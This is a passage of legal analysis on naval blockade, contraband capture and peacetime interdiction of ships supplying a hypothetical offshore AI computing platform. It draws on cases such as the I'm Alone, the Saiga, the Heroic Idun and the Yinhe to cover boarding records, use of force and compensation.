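The law of blockade may also allow ships to be captured some distance from the blockaded coast. Under the 1909 London Declaration, which never came into force but influenced later practice, a ship that has broken out of a blockade remains liable to capture as long as a ship of the blockading force is pursuing it. A tanker that slipped through a blockade of Kharg Island could therefore be captured off India, but only if the pursuit had continued all the way. Boarding a tanker found there with Iranian oil would be harder to defend if no blockading ship had pursued it.

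Another objection is that a ceasefire was in place when the blockade began. Iran called the blockade a violation of it, and Nevitt thinks that blockading a country would normally end a ceasefire. Precedents differ. The armistice of November 1918 left the Allied blockade of Germany in force, but Germany had signed those terms. In 1951 the Security Council told Egypt to stop restricting ships bound for Israel through the Suez Canal, reasoning that after more than two years of armistice, neither side could claim to be an active belligerent that needed to search ships. The objection to the Iran blockade was strongest during the quiet weeks of spring. Fighting has broken out repeatedly since July, making it easier for the United States to claim that the war is continuing.

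Governments also disagree about whether the war itself was lawful. The law of naval warfare applies equally to both sides either way. But if the war was an act of aggression, the United States could owe compensation even for a blockade that met every technical condition.

### The example platform under three owners

Suppose a state at war wants to stop deliveries to the example platform and has published a contraband list that includes AI chips and LNG. If all three supply ships fly neutral flags, whether the state may lawfully stop the deliveries depends on who owns the platform and what it does.

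| Platform owner | LNG carrier | Ship carrying the racks | Small supply vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy state | Capture if it works under enemy charter or orders; otherwise only as contraband | Capture the racks | Take the chips, let the food through |
| Enemy company | Capture if the company owns or charters it; otherwise as for an enemy state, but with a weaker military link | Capture if there is evidence of military use | Take the chips on the same evidence |
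| Neutral company | No capture | No capture unless the racks are going on to the enemy | No capture |

If the enemy's government owns the platform, a belligerent may be able to capture the gas carrier without relying on the contraband rules. A neutral ship is liable to capture when it operates directly under enemy control, orders or charter, whatever it carries. Because the platform needs gas so often, its operator would probably charter a carrier for a year or more rather than buy gas one voyage at a time, and that charter would make the ship liable to capture. A neutral seller that delivered a single cargo in its own ship would be in a better position, because the belligerent would have to prove that the gas was contraband and that the platform counted as an enemy destination.

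A private company based in the enemy state has less protection at sea than on land, where an occupying army may not confiscate private property. At sea a belligerent may capture enemy merchant ships and the goods in them, even if they have nothing to do with the war. A ship flying a neutral flag can still have enemy character because of its owner or charterer. But since 1856 enemy goods on a neutral ship have been protected from capture unless they are contraband. If the operator paid an independent neutral shipping line to bring the racks, the belligerent would have to rely on the contraband rules. Under the tests in the Iran notice, it would need evidence that the armed forces were among the platform's customers, so computers that served only shops and hospitals would not count as contraband.

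The computing barges themselves could be hard to classify, because the rules on capture deal with vessels and cargo, and a moored barge with no engines and no flag might be neither.

If a neutral company owns the platform, a belligerent has almost no power over its supplies, even if the company rents computers to the enemy's army. The chips and gas go to a neutral customer, and only data reaches the enemy. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality on land, a neutral state need not stop its companies from letting belligerents use their telegraph cables or radio equipment, provided it treats both sides alike. A neutral state whose company rented out computers could claim the same freedom.

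The neutral state might not be able to protect the gas carrier by sending a warship with it. A merchant ship under escort is normally exempt from search if the escort vouches for its cargo, but the San Remo rule covers only ships bound for a neutral port. The platform may not count as a port under that rule, and it may not count as a coast under the law of blockade either.

### If the platform is a military objective

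The legal position changes if the platform helps the enemy fight. Under the IIHL manual, a belligerent may attack an object that makes an effective contribution to military action, if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A data centre that chose bombing targets or analysed surveillance for the enemy's forces would probably qualify, even if most of its customers were civilians. If the platform counts as a ship, a neutral flag would not protect it, because neutral merchant ships lose their protection when they assist the enemy's intelligence system. If it counts as an installation, it could still be attacked under the general rule.

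The belligerent could then attack the platform instead of its supplies. It would have to weigh the military advantage against the expected crew deaths and the loss of services to civilians. The LNG in the two storage ships would make it difficult to plan a strike that kills few people.

The supply ships would be in more danger too. A neutral ship may be attacked if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and the manual gives carrying military materials as an example. Gas for a military data centre is arguably similar to fuel for a warship, and a merchant ship that refuels enemy warships may be attacked as an auxiliary to the enemy's armed forces. The comparison is stronger when the enemy's navy runs the platform than when the military rents a few racks from a commercial operator. Unless the ship is acting as an auxiliary, the attacker must normally warn it so that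 it can turn back or unload, and the attacker may fire only if it cannot first get the crew to safety.

A belligerent may sink a captured neutral ship for carrying contraband only in exceptional circumstances, when it cannot send the ship to port, divert it or release it, and when contraband makes up more than half the cargo by weight, value, volume or freight. The gas carrier easily meets the cargo test. The supply vessel might meet it too, although it is the smallest vessel, because a few trays of GPUs could be worth more than all the food on board. At $2 million a rack, each tray of four GPUs is worth about $100,000. The crew would still have to be safe before a navy sank the vessel, and a navy that could remove the trays would not need to sink it.

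A commander who could attack the platform must also choose methods that keep civilian casualties as low as feasible. The platform's operator could argue that the commander should turn back the gas carriers instead, which would black out most of the computers without killing anyone. The commander would reply that the stored gas would last weeks, or months if the operator kept only the military work running.

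## Carrying out a boarding and answering for mistakes

In peacetime, a government with a sound reason to board a supply ship can still lose in court over how it carried out the boarding. The two sides often give different accounts afterwards, as the EU and Turkey did about the minute a German team landed on the *Roseline A*. A legal adviser should therefore decide, before the boarding team leaves the warship, what the team will record.

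### The steps and the records

| Step | Record to keep |
|---|---|
| Grounds for suspicion | The information, its date and source, and every attempt to check it |
| Hailing | Audio of the radio calls and the positions of both ships |
| Flag state's reply | The request and answer in writing, who answered, when, and on what conditions |
| Master's consent | A signed note of what the master agreed to, or of the refusal |
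| Boarding | Video, names of the team, time of arrival and any force used |
| Search | Photographs of labels and serial numbers, and a list of the seals the team broke and replaced |
| Release, diversion or seizure | The legal basis, the flag state's permission, the length of the delay, and a statement on the ship's condition that the master has signed |

A 2026 judgment shows how much the first entry matters. In August 2022 Nigeria asked Equatorial Guinea, by WhatsApp and diplomatic note, to arrest the *Heroic Idun*, a large oil tanker flagged to the Marshall Islands. Nigeria claimed the tanker had tried to load crude oil without approval. A warship from Equatorial Guinea found the tanker in the EEZ of São Tomé and Príncipe, announced that it had "orders to shoot", and took the tanker to port. Equatorial Guinea held the ship and crew for 92 days, then handed them to Nigeria.

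ITLOS's *The M/T "Heroic Idun" (No. 2) Case* (2026) summarises the ruling against Equatorial Guinea, which had argued that it was suppressing piracy. UNCLOS requires "adequate grounds" for a piracy seizure, and the judges expected some corroboration, though not conclusive proof. Nigeria's messages described no attack on another ship, and Equatorial Guinea had made no inquiries in the roughly 60 hours before the interception. Gunn and Cyrson (2026), in *International tribunal case clarifies anti-piracy endorsement powers*, add that a state is still responsible when it acts at another state's request. A navy that stopped the example platform's gas carrier at Washington's request would itself have to defend the evidence, and would probably have had several days to check it.

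Days before the arrest in the same case, a Nigerian patrol boat with its tracking transponder switched off had approached the tanker in the evening. The crew feared pirates, and the master refused the patrol boat's instructions and sailed farther offshore. When hailing a ship, a warship should therefore state its name and nationality, keep its lights and transponder on, and give the master time to check with the shipowner.

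The flag state's reply needs to cover the people on board as well as the ship. In 2002 French commandos boarded the *Winner*, a Cambodian-flagged freighter, to look for cocaine. Cambodia had agreed in writing that France could stop the ship and take legal action against it, but the European Court of Human Rights held in *Medvedyev v. France* (2010) that France had unlawfully detained the crew on the 13-day voyage to Brest, because the agreement did not clearly extend to them.

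Permission from the flag state may also give the boarding government less authority than it assumes. *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2005), an entry in the Dutch treaty database Overheid.nl, reproduces a Danish reservation under which Denmark's permission means only that it will not complain of a breach of its sovereignty. The boarding officers would still need a power to search under their own country's law.

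Under Article 8bis of the SUA Protocol, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2005), the boarding state must tell the master that it intends to board and allow contact with the owner and the flag state at the earliest opportunity. Its officers must be in uniform or otherwise identifiable, and must show government identification on arrival. These are also sensible rules for boardings outside the protocol.

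Once aboard, the team should search only as far as its legal basis allows. Dunne compares some interdictions to a police officer stopping a car for a broken tail light in order to look in the boot. If the team is there to check the ship's nationality, opening a container of servers would invite that criticism. Under the SUA Protocol, a team with permission to search must promptly report the results to the flag state, and it may detain the ship only with that state's authorisation.

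### Warnings first, force last

The *I'm Alone* was a Canadian schooner that smuggled liquor to the United States during Prohibition. On 20 March 1929 a US Coast Guard cutter off Louisiana ordered it to stop, relying on a treaty that allowed Americans to board British and Canadian ships within an hour's sailing of the coast. The captain refused, and the cutter chased the schooner for two days. A second cutter then joined and sank the schooner by gunfire more than 200 miles offshore. One man drowned.

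Canada and the United States referred the case to two commissioners, one from each country's highest court. In their final report of January 1935, they accepted that, if the pursuit was lawful, the Coast Guard could use necessary and reasonable force to board the schooner, search it and bring it into port. The Coast Guard might even have been blameless if that force had sunk the schooner by accident. But it had sunk the schooner on purpose, which nothing in the treaty or international law could justify. The commissioners recommended that the United States apologise and pay $25,000 to Canada and $25,666.50 for the captain and crew. They awarded nothing for the ship or the liquor, because the real owners were American.

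A later inquiry applied similar limits to the Danish frigate that fired on the Scottish trawler *Red Crusader* near the Faroe Islands in 1961. The frigate had fired solid shot without warning and endangered the crew without proven need. ITLOS cited both cases in *M/V "Saiga" (No. 2)* (1999), its ruling on a tanker that Guinea arrested for selling fuel to fishing boats. The ruling sets out the usual sequence for stopping a ship. An officer first gives a recognised signal to stop, by sound or light. If the ship carries on, the officer may take other measures, such as firing across its bows. The officer may use force against the ship only as a last resort, after a further warning, and must make every effort to avoid endangering life.

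The Guinean officers followed none of this. The *Saiga* was unarmed, heavily laden and low in the water, with a top speed of 10 knots, so they could have boarded it without much difficulty. Instead they fired live rounds at it from a fast patrol boat. Once aboard, they met no resistance but shot indiscriminately on deck and used gunfire to stop the engine, badly wounding two people. In *MV Saiga (No. 2) Case*, Drew, a specialist in the law of naval operations, considers the ruling the best guide to modern practice among the three cases.

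The wording of Article 8bis is slightly tighter. Officers must avoid force unless they need it to protect themselves or the people on board, or unless someone obstructs them. Even then, they may use only the minimum that is necessary and reasonable.

Stopping a gas carrier would be harder and more dangerous. It sails at about 19 knots, and its deck may be 15 metres above the water, so a team could not climb aboard from a small boat as the Guineans could have done. Its engines also usually burn gas from the cargo. During the Iran blockade, American forces disabled ships by firing at their engine rooms or sterns, but they claimed wartime powers to do so. In peacetime, a court would ask why the navy had not followed the carrier and gone back to the flag state, since the platform still had weeks of gas left.

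### Orders to leave the platform

A navy may prefer to order the carrier away without boarding it, but this can also breach freedom of navigation. In the *Heroic Idun* case, the warship made the tanker change course by threatening to shoot, and the judges found that this alone was a breach unless a treaty exception justified it.

In *Guyana v. Suriname*, Surinamese patrol boats told a rig to leave a site where Guyana had licensed a Canadian company, CGX, to drill. Quimbee's *Arbitral Award Between Guyana and Suriname* quotes the warning that otherwise "the consequences will be yours". Suriname argued that it was enforcing its law against unlicensed drilling. The arbitrators accepted that a state may use force in law enforcement if force is unavoidable, reasonable and necessary, according to the headnote of the published award, *Guyana/Suriname*. But they thought the order was closer to a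 military threat than to policing, and so breached both the UN Charter and UNCLOS. Suriname could not excuse it as a countermeasure. Guyana won a declaration but no money.

Some lawyers doubt that the arbitrators had the power to rule on the Charter. International Law Observer's *Guyana Suriname Arbitration under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention* argues that they confused the law they could apply with the disputes they could decide. That criticism is about which court may hear such a claim, so it does not make the order lawful.

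The ruling fits the example platform well if the platform has a flag state, which could complain as Guyana did. The Charter's ban protects states, so it may not cover threats against a platform that nobody has registered. The carrier tied up alongside would still have a flag state, and a broadcast that frightened the carrier away could breach that state's rights.

An officer can reduce the risk by stating the legal basis for the order and the next lawful step. For example, "We are asking Liberia for permission to board you" is defensible, but "leave or face the consequences" is not. The recording of the call would be the main evidence either way.

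### The *Yinhe*

The best-known unfounded interdiction involved no boarding on the high seas. In late July 1993, American agencies received intelligence that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was taking thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, which is used to make nerve gas, to Iran. *Spy vs Spy* (van Heijst, 2018) excerpts an interview in which John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, recalled that officials thought the intelligence was "solid gold". The president's national security adviser was determined that the ship should not reach Iran.

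American diplomats first asked China privately to turn the *Yinhe* around. China checked and said the chemicals were not on board. In early August it made the dispute public and accused Washington of bullying, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, which waited outside the Gulf for about three weeks with 28 people on board while diplomats looked for a port that would take it. A boat from the United Arab Emirates brought water, vegetables and fruit.

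Singapore's customs officers had already tried to look inside the suspect container. Tkacik recalled that they found it on the ship's cargo list, but the crew had stowed the containers so tightly that nobody could open the doors.

Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993) described the compromise, under which the ship would dock at Dammam, Saudi Arabia, and Saudi officials would direct the search with help from American experts. The ship arrived on 27 August. The inspectors went straight to the suspect container and found toys and ballpoint pens. They then opened all the others, 628 by the count in Roanoke Times' *China Rebukes U.S. Error*. On 4 September the three governments signed a statement that the cargo included no chemical weapons materials.

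The State Department called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but did not apologise. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported that China demanded a public apology and compensation for all its financial losses, and called the United States a "self-styled world cop". The United States does not appear to have paid. It had boarded the ship only with China's consent and followed it in waters open to every navy, so China had no obvious legal claim.

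Nobody has established what went wrong. Some American officials said privately that the crew must have unloaded or dumped the chemicals on the way. Hua Di, a former Chinese missile engineer, said his sources had told him that the chemicals were on the original loading list but Chinese customs had barred their export (Stanford University News Service). Tkacik could not rule out that China had planted the information, or that the container had missed the ship.

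Tkacik said that Chinese officials afterwards responded to American intelligence claims by bringing up the *Yinhe*. Twelve years later, UPI's *China Won't Sign On To PSI* (2005) reported that China had refused to join the PSI and that a senior Chinese official cited doubts about the legality of interdictions. China would probably have objected to an American-led boarding scheme anyway, but the *Yinhe* gave it an example that other governments remember. The incident also makes Beijing less likely to accept American assurances about what is in a container.

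If the ship carrying the example platform's racks flew the Chinese flag, the United States would do best to repeat the Dammam arrangement much earlier, with a third country leading the search in a port the ship was already due to visit.

### Finding the chips

Chips would be easier to search for than chemicals in some ways, because the example platform needs so many. If a dozen crated racks fitted in each 40-foot container, the 6,700 racks would fill about 560 containers. That is close to the *Yinhe*'s load, which took about a week to search in a port with cranes. At sea, a team could open only the containers whose doors it could reach, but with a shipment this large, any of those would probably hold racks.

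The harder task is to show that the servers are controlled, because two processors can look alike and have different legal status. Nvidia's H800, for instance, was an H100 with slower links to other chips, and Nvidia sold it in China until the United States tightened its rules in 2023. A boarding officer cannot measure a chip's performance in a ship's hold and would have to rely on part and serial numbers, which smugglers may have replaced. The team should photograph the numbers and send them to the manufacturer, whose sales records would show the first buyer.

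A genuine serial number proves only what the chip is. Whether the shipment is illegal depends on where the chip is going, who will use it and whether the exporter has a licence, so the cargo documents and the crew's sailing orders matter as much as the hardware.

A search can also damage the cargo. Salt air and rough handling could ruin a server rack worth $2 million, and a buyer may reject a container with a broken seal. The boarding team should open as few containers as it can, fit numbered seals afterwards and have the master sign the list.

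Delay could cost more than damage. In the *Saiga* case the tribunal set interest at 6% a year on most losses. On a cargo worth more than $13 billion, that would be over $2 million a day. A court might not allow interest on the whole value of cargo that the navy returned intact, but a week's delay would put the claim in the range of the tribunal's largest award.

### Holding a gas carrier

LNG evaporates even in insulated tanks, at roughly 0.1% of a full cargo a day on a modern ship, or about 78 tonnes a day for the example platform's carrier. The ship burns this gas in its engines under way. It needs much less power at anchor, so the crew must turn the surplus back into liquid, if the ship has the equipment, or burn it off. Otherwise, pressure builds in the tanks until the ship has to release methane into the air.

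A 92-day detention like the *Heroic Idun*'s would use up about 9% of the cargo, or 7,200 tonnes of gas, worth $3.6 million at $500 a tonne. That is in addition to lost hire, which the tribunal put at $5.9 million for the *Heroic Idun*.

The navy must also leave enough trained people on board. Equatorial Guinea moved part of the tanker's crew ashore and refused to let them return to bring the crew up to the minimum safe number, which the judges found unlawful. Leaving an LNG carrier short of trained crew could lead to an explosion.

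Guinea had sold the *Saiga*'s diesel, and the tribunal ordered it to pay $875,256 for the fuel, with interest at 8% to cover lost profit. On the same principle, a government that seized the carrier could owe about $39 million for the gas. Turning the ship around and letting its owner sell the cargo elsewhere would cost far less, because the owner would claim only for lost time and any fall in price.

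### People on a platform without power

The platform's crew could still have power if the gas supply were cut off. Two megawatts, a generous allowance for the living quarters, would use about seven tonnes of gas a day, compared with 3,500 at full output. The operator could easily reserve enough gas for this by switching off the computers in time.

The navy should not rely on the operator to do so. Under the *Saiga* ruling, considerations of humanity apply in the law of the sea, and the SUA Protocol requires states to take account of safety of life at sea. Every captain also has a general duty to help people in danger, so the warship that turned the gas away might have to evacuate the crew. Before the first diversion, the government should warn the platform, ask how many people are on board and how much gas is left, and offer to take off anyone who wants to leave. It should keep a record of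 those offers to answer any later claim that it used the crew as a means of pressure.

### Who pays

| Legal basis | When the boarding state owes compensation | Where a claim can go |
|---|---|---|
| Right of visit, UNCLOS Article 110 | The suspicion was unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it | ITLOS, the International Court of Justice or arbitration |
| Seizure for piracy, UNCLOS Article 106 | There were no adequate grounds | As above |
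| SUA Protocol | The grounds were unfounded, or the measures were unlawful or excessive | "Effective recourse" from the boarding state; between states, arbitration and then the International Court of Justice, unless one has opted out |
| American boarding agreements | As the boarding state's own law provides | That state's courts, with talks between the two governments |

Liability under Article 110 does not depend on fault, so a navy that had good reason to think a supply ship was stateless must still pay for the delay if it was wrong.

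The SUA rule is broader in its wording but vague about how to claim compensation. During the negotiations, shipowners and trade unions complained in ICS, ISF and ICFTU's *Comments on draft article 8bis (8)(b)* (2004) that the draft gave no assurance that compensation would be available. The final text provides for "effective recourse" but does not name a court, a time limit or a fund. Under it, the flag state is not liable merely because it authorised the boarding.

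ITLOS treats a ship, its crew and everyone with an interest in its voyage as a unit, so the flag state can claim for all of them. The *Heroic Idun* award was €2 million for an unlawful fine and about $12 million for other losses, including nearly $4.2 million for what the crew suffered. The crew did not have to sue in Equatorial Guinea's courts first, because they were there only as a result of the arrest. A tribunal that treats the ship as a unit might also compensate owners from the boarding state, which the *I'm Alone* commissioners refused to do.

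Flag states gain little for themselves by suing. In the *Saiga* case, the tribunal rejected Saint Vincent's claims for lost registration income and for its officials' time. Whether a small registry sues will therefore depend largely on whether the shipowner pushes for it and pays the lawyers.

UNCLOS also lets states exclude disputes about military activities from its compulsory procedures, and Britain, China, France and Russia have done so. A government sued over a boarding might call it a military operation to try to keep the case out of court. But that would concede much of the argument that Suriname lost, because a military operation against a foreign ship is much harder to justify than policing.

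### Claims against the United States

The United States is not a party to UNCLOS, so no flag state can take it to ITLOS without its agreement. It still has a duty to compensate for unfounded visits, because it ratified the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which has the same rule as UNCLOS. Liberia and Panama are not parties to the 1958 convention. They could argue that the rule is customary law, but they would need a court with jurisdiction.

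A shipowner could sue in an American federal court under the laws that allow maritime claims against the government, but the record is not encouraging. In 2011 an American frigate on a counter-piracy mission fired on a Taiwanese fishing boat that pirates had hijacked, and the boat's captain was later found dead. His widow sued, but a federal appeal court dismissed the case in *Wu Tien Li-Shou v. United States* (2015), partly on the ground that judges should not second-guess military decisions. A claim over a Coast Guard boarding under a treaty with Liberia might fare better, because such a boarding looks more like police work.

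Otherwise Liberia would have to persuade Washington to accept a special tribunal. The *Heroic Idun* case reached ITLOS through such an agreement, and Canada obtained a commission for the sinking of the *I'm Alone*. The commission delivered its final report nearly six years after the sinking and recommended payments of about $50,000.
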